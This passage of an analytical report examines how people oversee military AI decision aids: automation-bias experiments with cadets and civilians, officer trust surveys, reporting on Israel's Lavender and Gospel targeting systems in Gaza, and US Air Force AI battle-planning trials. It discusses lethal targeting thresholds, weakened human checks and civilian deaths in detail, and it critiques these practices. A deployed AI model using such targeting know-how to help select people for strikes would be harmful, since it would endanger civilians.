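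People also switched more often when the source was described as well tested, and in that case a human analyst persuaded them most. When the source was described as still in testing, the algorithm persuaded them more than the analyst did. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer an algorithm to an analyst when neither has been fully tested. But the description of an algorithm's testing made much less difference to people with below-average trust in AI, so good test results may not be enough to persuade an operator who distrusts AI.

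People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The perfect scorers switched more often for a well-tested algorithm (about 20% of the time) than for one still in testing (16%), while people with low scores switched about equally often for both.

### The cadets' results

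For the 2026 study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take a survey. The 236 who finished it earned bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The study compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
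| Changed answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, source well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, source still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Refused right AI advice (easier rounds) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, without explaining why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.

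The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them. Whether the source was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of better calibration. Trusting a well-tested source more is sensible if the description is true, but here the well-tested sources were wrong just as often, so the cadets' extra trust was misplaced. Relying on such descriptions could make cadets more vulnerable than the public to a system like the Air Force's overconfident missile recogniser.

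The last two rows probably include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start, although the paper says they cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The paper counts 1,592 such rounds. If 702 people each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 1,560 rounds with advice, of which about 780 would be contradictions.

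For wrong advice, this mostly makes the switching rates look low. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at easier rounds with wrong AI advice, and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the public switched to the wrong answer 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. The cadets still did better, and the difference was statistically significant.

The "refused" row is much less useful. A cadet who had already said "enemy" when the AI correctly said "enemy" kept that answer and was probably counted as refusing good advice. The row contains 229 cases among the cadets. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, then in about 200 of those cases the cadet had agreed with the AI. The row therefore can't support the paper's conclusions that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and that cadets were as averse as the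 public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching made the cadets better at using advice. All cadets receive military training and some teaching about AI, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets also disagreed, on balance, that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

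The cadets' practice scores showed that they were much better at recognising the aircraft, so a simpler explanation may be that they had less reason to change their answers. The cadets differed from the public in two ways, switching less and paying more attention to testing, and civilians with perfect practice scores differed from those with low scores in the same ways.

Skill at recognising aircraft may also do more than resistance to bad advice to reduce the errors that remain after review. Suppose that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as those during practice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets would have started with the same wrong answer as the AI 23% of the time and switched to it another 8%, leaving 31% of their final answers wrong. For the public, the figures would be 48% and 18%, a total of 66%. The cadets would have caught 69% of the AI's errors (c in the earlier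 formula), and the public 34%. Of that 35-point difference, 25 points would come from the cadets' better recognition of the aircraft and 10 from their greater resistance to the advice.

Kahn and colleagues tried to rule out skill as the reason for those 10 points. Their statistical model adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. None of the other factors had a detectable effect. This is evidence against skill as the explanation, but five practice aircraft are too few to measure a person's skill well. If every member of the public had the same ability, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Most of the variation in their scores may therefore be luck, and adjusting for such scores removes only part of any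 real difference in skill.

The same model also casts doubt on the idea that AI education made the difference. The cadets had much more AI background than the public, averaging 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25, but background didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. If West Point's training did help, it may have done so through general practice in making decisions rather than lessons about AI.

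The groups also differed in ways that the model didn't cover. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little, because recognising the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from those three extra years. Three more years of exposure might have made the public switch either more or less often, depending on where they started on Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

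Effort could be another reason. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, even though they had unlimited time and a clear view, so some may have misunderstood the rules or not tried very hard. No lives depended on the answers in either group, and the cadets received their bonus for finishing the survey, not for identifying the aircraft correctly.

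Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence that training works. Horowitz was more cautious in the same article, saying that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The paper leaves the cause open. To test whether the training works, West Point could give a random half of its new cadets the lessons on AI before the experiment and the other half afterwards. Letting everyone practise until they could identify the aircraft equally well would also help.

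### Random advice about drone strikes

Participants deferred to the AI more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first involved 135 students and the second 423 people online. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to treat the simulation as if real lives depended on it.

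In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had shown. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said it could be wrong, but it did not analyse the images at all. It disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, regardless of who was right.

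| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The middle row includes people who were right to change their answer, so it doesn't show how many correct first answers were abandoned, but the fall in accuracy gives a minimum. Among the online participants, accuracy fell by 23.7 points from 65%, so they abandoned at least 36% of their correct first answers when the robot disagreed. The three figures for the students imply that they abandoned about half, assuming that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree.

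The robot's human appearance explains little of this. In the online experiment, a talking humanoid changed people's answers in 67.9% of disagreements, and a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box did so in 65.1%. Uncertainty probably mattered more. Students who changed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The online participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and they got no feedback that might have corrected this impression.

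In both experiments, participants were less likely to change their answer if they had first identified the people as civilians than if they had identified them as enemies. A bad recommendation to hold fire may therefore be more persuasive than a bad recommendation to attack, at least among people reluctant to kill.

Holbrook's participants gave way in 58–67% of disagreements, compared with at most about 46% in the aircraft survey, even after its switching rate is converted to the same measure. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare visible features with a rule, whereas in Holbrook's drone task the symbol had gone and they had to rely on memory. An imagery analyst who can see a vehicle inside a detector's box is in a position more like that of the aircraft participants. An officer who receives a target nomination without the intelligence behind it is closer to the position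 of Holbrook's students, and might be as easily swayed as they were even after good training.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for tests on people with relevant expertise. They also suggest making people think for a set time before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. In both the drone and the aircraft experiments, participants already gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so making an independent first judgement doesn't by itself stop people from abandoning it.

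### What US officers say they would trust

Surveys of serving officers involve people with much more military experience, but they measure opinions rather than decisions. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and professor at the Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). The officers read about an imaginary war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Nine features of the descriptions varied at random, including the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust in each version, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

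Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust, which averaged only 0.47 for the technologies that caused the most. Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, but 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable.

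These priorities are sensible, and they contradict the idea that officers automatically trust whatever technology they receive. But the survey gave officers the precision and the casualties in advance. An officer reviewing a real nomination often knows neither, and may have only the supplier's description of how well the system performed in tests. The sample was also small. *Trust but verify*, an earlier account of the survey from the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses and says they don't represent the US military as a whole.

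Officers who have little trust in a system may still be willing to use it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) describes another survey at the two colleges, in which officers rated their trust in AI and their support for adopting it. They supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that goes against their preferences. An officer in that position could doubt a recommendation and still approve it, which an observer might mistake for automation bias.

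More educated officers trusted AI less, which broadly fits the falling part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, although general education is not the same as knowledge of AI. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the technology survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities across the United States. The cadets, who were younger, trusted AI more than the senior officers did, according to the Modern War Institute article. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

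The West Point cadets' restraint may therefore not extend to future officers who train elsewhere, though the two groups answered very different questions. Behaviour may also vary with the stakes. An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, according to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

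## Lavender and Gospel: reports from Gaza and an experiment with Israeli soldiers

The aversion in that experiment contrasts with the accounts of Israeli intelligence officers, who told a reporter that their army had adopted an AI system's targets in the Gaza war with very little checking. The war began after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Ben Daniel notes in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), a critical essay in the magazine +972, that Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Both the officers' accounts and the experiment concern decision-support systems.

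### What each system produces

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to attack, such as buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems. It describes Gospel as software that combines the estimates of hundreds of algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. An analyst vets Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

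Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day. The comparison probably exaggerates the software's contribution. The higher figure comes from a short war in 2021, and an officer told the sociologist Ori Schwarz that fighting reveals more targets because militants become careless about security. Schwarz, who interviewed Israeli reserve officers for an article in *Big Data & Society*, also reports that Gospel looks for places that resemble targets the military has already approved. Past approvals therefore act as labels, and if analysts approved targets on weak evidence, the system will look for more like them.

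In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 and its sister site Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Lavender program gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics known members share and then looked for them among most of the territory's 2.3 million residents. According to The Washington Post, a person's score could rise because they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files or often changed address and phone number.

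Changes of address and phone may have become poor evidence once the bombing started. In peacetime, someone who keeps moving may be hiding, but in a war most people who move are fleeing. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, or hand them to a friend or a wife. Unless engineers retrained Lavender on wartime data, this would be a distribution shift caused by changes in people's behaviour rather than in the landscape or camera angle. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

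### What the officers described

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. Four of them said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. At first the army used Lavender's lists only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the program had picked someone.

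One officer told Abraham of normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. This is one person's account of their own practice, though people often quote the figure as if it described everyone. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

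The pace depended heavily on how long each check took. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the centre that produced targets. If all of them had done nothing but check Lavender's 37,000 names, they would have finished in 41 minutes at 20 seconds a name, about six hours at three minutes a name, and 51 twelve-hour days at five hours a name.

Checking that the target is a man can catch an error only when the person wrongly marked is a woman. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, police officers, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. If 20 of the 100 people wrongly marked in the earlier invented example of 1,000 nominations were women, the check would leave 80 errors among 980 approvals, or 8.2%.

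Once an officer had approved a name, other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the person and alerted the army when they entered the family home. The air force then bombed them there. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

### The military's account

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. It also said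 commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, which contradicts the officers' account of a fixed allowance. The military told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage.

The two accounts of procedure may both be true, since the statement sets out what the rules require and the officers described what people did. But the accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender makes predictions, and the evidence on that point favours the officers. Three people told The Washington Post about Lavender's scores. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science centre described a system that rates people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions.

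Evidence about how carefully officers checked the names Lavender produced is much harder to test. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

### Fewer sources and fewer Arabic specialists

The Washington Post's sources blamed the checks around the software as much as the software. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Two people said that at the start of the war the military began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, instead of two. A soldier said some poorly trained colleagues attacked people with no corroboration. Another person thought halving the work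 was acceptable in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit behind these systems, had also cut Arabic specialists, who were among the people best placed to notice mistakes. By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. An internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic-language software misunderstood slang.

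Some analysts still caught serious errors. Schwarz cites a press report that AI had mistaken a list of high-school students taking an exam for a list of possible militants, an error that could have made 1,000 teenagers targets before officers corrected it. Anyone who read the list in Arabic could have seen the mistake, but not someone who looked only at the resulting scores.

An officer told Schwarz that he had run a live comparison in which AI was right more often than intelligence officers, and that bombing based on the officers' judgements would therefore have killed more innocent people. The Washington Post reports an audit in which a language tool did worse than a human officer would have. Both reports could be true if they concern different tools.

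### Choosing a threshold and a definition

Lavender's score does not determine whom the army treats as a target. Somebody has to choose the score above which a person goes on the list. The invented figures below show what may happen as that threshold falls:

| Lowest score on the list | People listed | Listed in error | Error share | Error share among the people just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
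| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | – |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 15% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 14,000 | 35% | 60% |

If the score has any predictive value, the people added each time the threshold is lowered are more likely to be wrongly listed than those already on the list. A spot check at a threshold of 80 would find 10% wrongly listed, but most of the people added by lowering the threshold to 70 would be errors.

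A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that 37,000 was the system's peak output and that the number kept changing with the threshold. The 10% error rate came from a sample drawn two weeks into the war, and the officers didn't report that anyone repeated the check after the threshold changed. The estimate that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, which is 10% of 37,000, is therefore unreliable and probably too low.

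The danger of a low threshold depends on how carefully analysts check the extra candidates it produces. An officer told Schwarz that investigating a candidate scored below 80% would normally waste the time of Gospel's users, but that they could lower this threshold. Doing so only takes up more of analysts' time if they examine each extra candidate properly, but some people die because of it if analysts hardly check at all. Choosing the threshold therefore requires knowing how well the score predicts membership, how much checking will follow and how much harm a mistake would do. An engineer can estimate the first, but commanders, lawyers and intelligence officers have to judge the other two.

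They also have to define a "member". One of Abraham's sources asked whether the term covers someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. The program would then have learned how such people communicate and looked for others like them.

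A broad definition can also make the system look more accurate. Suppose analysts check 300 names and find that 270 have a link to Hamas, an accuracy of 90%. If 30 of those 270 are civil servants who do no fighting, only 240 of the 300, or 80%, belong to the armed wing. The military's own statement counts members of an organised armed group and people who directly take part in hostilities as lawful targets. Working for a ministry does not by itself meet either test. A reviewer who uses the broad definition will approve the civil servants as targets however long the check takes, so c is zero for these errors.

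Before anyone reviewed individual names, commanders had also decided that the army could bomb junior militants at home. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars it had done this only to senior commanders, a few dozen people whom staff could investigate one at a time. Even perfect reviews of each name would not have limited the total harm. If the allowance was 15 civilians per strike, 1,000 approved strikes could be expected to kill up to 15,000 civilians without any single strike exceeding it.

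Schwarz argues that even an error-free system could have led to mass killing, because the software gave each of thousands of strikes its own justification. Shereshevsky (2026) makes a related legal argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The laws of war allow attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies used to leave many of these targets alone, partly because they couldn't find them all. Software that finds far more targets removes that limit. He says the argument is theoretical, and that nobody yet knows whether an army without such software would destroy much less.

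### An experiment with a copy of a real system

Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, also thinks legal scholars have assumed without evidence that automation bias occurs in targeting. He tested the assumption with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of Haifa in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

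*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description from the University of Haifa, outlines an experimental survey in which participants considered simulated strikes and assessed intelligence from either AI or human analysts. This design lets the researchers measure how the source of a recommendation affects the decision.

Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. A reader who summarised the paper on Schneier's blog says that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike. The reader also says that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved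 more strikes.

The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations. He reports the direction of the gap but not its size, so it is unclear how much the gap would matter to a targeting staff.

The result also depends on comparing AI with a human analyst. Suppose, with invented figures, that participants approved 60% of strikes recommended by an analyst and 50% of those recommended by AI, when the facts justified only 40%. They would be averse to the algorithm relative to the analyst, but would still approve too many of its strikes. In the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues could check each decision against a right answer, whereas a difference in approval rates shows only which source people prefer.

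### Why the officers' accounts and the experiment differ

Participants in the experiment could prefer the human analysts because they knew which recommendations came from AI. Senior Israeli commanders may not have known this about the recommendations they received. According to The Washington Post, analysts in the Israeli military could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. A former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew.

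Schwarz's interviews suggest that the aversion was real and that developers worked around it. One officer said that the military had built an enormous number of systems and then abandoned them because users didn't trust them. A developer said that analysts who heard a target came from "just the model" would start again from scratch, so his team showed them that Sharon, a colleague with an excellent reputation, had already reviewed it. Sharon did check the targets, so trusting her was reasonable. But if analysts then checked less themselves, they were more likely to miss her mistakes.

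The officers who used Lavender weren't necessarily showing automation bias either. They knew of the 10% error rate, and Abraham's sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat the program's choices as an order. One said that even if you aren't sure about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine". Another said that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and accepted that civilians would die by mistake. The officers, or their superiors, had decided to accept the risk of error. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would achieve little if they had no authority to act on their doubts.

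There was also heavy pressure to find targets. B. said superiors shouted at his team to bring more. Ben Daniel repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion held about 48 hours into the war. In that account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets. Survey participants are not under this pressure. They can turn down a strike without having to find another, and they don't have thousands of names waiting.

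It is less clear how knowing that nobody would die affected the soldiers in the experiment. People may take more care over a real strike, or anger and grief may make them less careful. B., who had lost people on 7 October, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If vengeful people approve more strikes, a war might raise approval of human and AI recommendations equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

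Neither group is necessarily typical of the people who reviewed Lavender's lists. Officers who talk to a magazine critical of the war may be unusually troubled by what they saw, although B. and at least one other defended the system. The Washington Post's separate interviews support the officers' account of reduced checks, but some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. Participants in the experiment may have wanted to look careful in front of researchers, and although they were military personnel, vetting targets was not necessarily their job.

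The officers' accounts are better evidence than the experiment of what happened in some units in late 2023, but the experiment better measures soldiers' preferences when they know the source and are free to refuse.

### When explanations raise acceptance

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which Schneier reproduces, concludes that explanations reduce aversion to AI recommendations and promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) investigates transparency as a remedy for algorithm aversion, which can persist even when the algorithm leads to better outcomes. Greater acceptance is an improvement if the algorithm is better, but nobody can assume that of a system whose error rate varies with the threshold and the definition of a member.

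Suppose that reviewers approve 70% of right nominations and 70% of wrong ones. Source data might raise both figures to 80%. The share of errors among approved nominations would stay the same, and more wrong ones would get through. Or source data might raise approval of right nominations to 80% and cut approval of wrong ones to 40%, which would be much better. If one nomination in ten is wrong, total approvals rise from 70% to 80% in the first case and to 76% in the second. Because acceptance rises in both cases, a higher acceptance rate can't show which one happened. The researchers would need scenarios in which they know some nominations are wrong.

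Source data help a reviewer most when they reveal something the score does not show. A reviewer might learn that a man shares a WhatsApp group with a militant, recently changed his phone and has moved house twice. The same may be true of a civil defence worker whose home was bombed. These details explain why the software gave the man a high score, but a reviewer who takes them as confirmation of the score is counting the same evidence twice. The civilian studies of explanations suggest that feedback might correct this habit, but reviewers of air strikes seldom get any.

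Schwarz's interviewees wanted an explanation that a colleague could challenge. One said that software might give a high rank to a place because several militants visit it, when it could be a very good restaurant. An analyst who knows the street can suggest that alternative and look for evidence of it, such as other customers. Another interviewee described senior staff testing an analyst's account with rival interpretations, and legal representatives asking what explanation he would give in The Hague for the strike. The same interviewee said that a tired analyst sometimes just put the target in the pool. Schwarz thinks that these stories about individual targets helped to make mass bombing seem legitimate. Requiring a story prevents mistakes only if targets with weak stories are rejected, and Schwarz gives no figure for how often that happened.

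## The US Air Force planning trials: experts as competitors and as judges

Gospel and Lavender propose what or whom to attack. The US Air Force has been testing software for a later step, choosing the aircraft, weapons and support for the attack. Air Force specialists also did this work without the software, so the trials provide scores for both experts and machines on the same kind of problem, which the Gaza evidence lacks.

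The specialists were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a ground centre or a radar plane. The Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each trial covered one decision from a model of command. The model divides command into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

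### Two weeks beside the operators

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) gives the schedule for the first trial. Developers began by watching a crew work through a simulated battle. They then had about six working days, with an optional test run halfway, to write software for crews to use in the final runs. The laboratory wanted to know how many decisions the crews missed, how fast and accurate they were, and how much confidence they had in the results.

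In the second trial, the software had to produce a ranked list of weapons for each target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that this is slow to do by hand because a strike may need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The crew must also consider the weather, the risk to civilians and which forces are available.

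Developers often sat next to the battle managers during 45-minute simulations, and some played through the scenario themselves while airmen explained it. The developers asked what codenames in a chat log meant and what each crew member did, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025). Mohan said the companies learned from the feedback to speak the operators' language, so that the tools fitted the way crews already worked.

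The third trial required complete courses of action. A bomber, for example, can approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, intelligence or attacks on air defences. Other problems included rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports.

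Most of the published results come from the military's own press staff. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first trial, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers the third.

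| | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible and allowed | Match weapons to targets | Build courses of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options as people alone | Not given |
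| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's | 97% of plans viable for the best tools, 48% for people |

### Plans that ignored the clouds

In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person checking them all in that hour would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each. The tools therefore ranked their solutions by how well they served the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation should achieve. A crew would read only the top of the list, so the accuracy of the first few options matters much more than the average over all 6,000. The Air Force hasn't said whether its accuracy figure measures the top options or the average.

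In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs the trials, told reporters that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. The faults were subtle, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He was describing the second trial, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*; the third had only just begun. He said the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three.

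Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the trials, told DefenseScoop that some experiments had produced wrong answers because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A person would have considered the weather without being told to. A battle manager reviewing the output is well placed to catch this kind of error, because they know both the weather and the weapon's limits. The reviewer of the clinic still listed as a barracks, by contrast, had only the same outdated entry as the software.

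General Claude's remark is compatible with the official finding that the software was as accurate as people, since people also propose plans that won't work. But people and software can make different kinds of errors at the same rate. Software without weather data will ignore the weather every time it is cloudy, a mistake that a tired battle manager may make once.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team running the trials, told DefenseScoop that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of viable and valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. If so, one fault caused about two-thirds of the company's bad recommendations. As with the Maven algorithm that did worse when the weather changed, telling the developer about the pattern would achieve more than rejecting bad recommendations one at a time. The 90% figure is an estimate, and a correction designed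 around 20 known problems may do less for new ones.

The third trial may not have tested whether anyone had solved the weather problem. Finney told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather was an important part of the trial, but Ohlund told Henley that it wasn't a primary focus. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay. Such announcements are much harder to overlook than a sensor unsuited to the cloud cover.

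### 97% against 48%

Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution about the third trial's headline comparison. The 97% came from one company's tool, and the company had first converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool produced its plans in less than a minute, but only after days of human preparation, which the comparison leaves out.

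The people were working outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. But SIGNAL Media reports that the group also included senior operators. The participants used unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure.

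Both the people and the software had received about 20 pages of briefing material, including the chances that particular missiles and jammers would defeat a given target. People often forgot or misremembered it when they had to decide. The human score of 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how well battle managers do their ordinary work. It's still relevant to a major war, which would probably also be stressful and unfamiliar. The trial can't separate skill at planning from memory of the briefing. If a searchable copy of the briefing and a simple checklist raised the human score to 80%, much of the software's advantage would have come from its memory.

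Comparing the best tool with typical people also exaggerates the difference. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each with an 80% chance of producing a viable plan, and judges marked 30 plans from each. On average, luck would lift the top score to nearly 90%. Such luck can't explain a 49-point gap, but a force choosing software needs to know how the other tools did. Breaking Defense reports only that "at least one" made fewer errors than people, so some of the others may have made more errors than people did. The Air Force hasn't published the best human crew's score either.

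### Who decided that a plan was viable

In its public accounts, the Air Force does not name the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. It also omits the number of plans, though this may be the least serious gap. If 97% meant 32 plans out of 33, and 48% meant 12 out of 25, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a difference. However, that calculation treats each plan as an independent test, and if a tool produces many variations on one idea for one problem, they will tend to pass or fail together.

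Knowing the source could have biased the judges in either direction. Any judge who had spent two weeks helping developers might have wanted the developers' tools to succeed. But the Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* preferred recommendations from human analysts when they knew the source. Judges with the same preference would have marked the software too harshly.

Expert opinion has to serve as the standard for judging the plans because nobody carried them out. There is no known right answer to compare them with, as there is when checking whether a detector's box contains a missile launcher. Experts can still judge plans, even though they produced viable ones only 48% of the time, because checking a plan is often easier than making one. With enough time and a table of fuel limits and missile ranges, a battle manager can find the flaw in a plan they might have proposed themselves under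 pressure.

"Viable" is also a low standard. A viable plan may still waste scarce missiles or risk a tanker aircraft for a minor target. The percentage of viable plans rewards repetition, since a tool that offered 10 versions of one viable plan would score 100%. A commander needs at least one good plan and a way to recognise it. If a crew proposed three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, it would have at least one viable plan 86% of the time. The crews would look much better by that measure, although somebody would still have to choose which plan to use.

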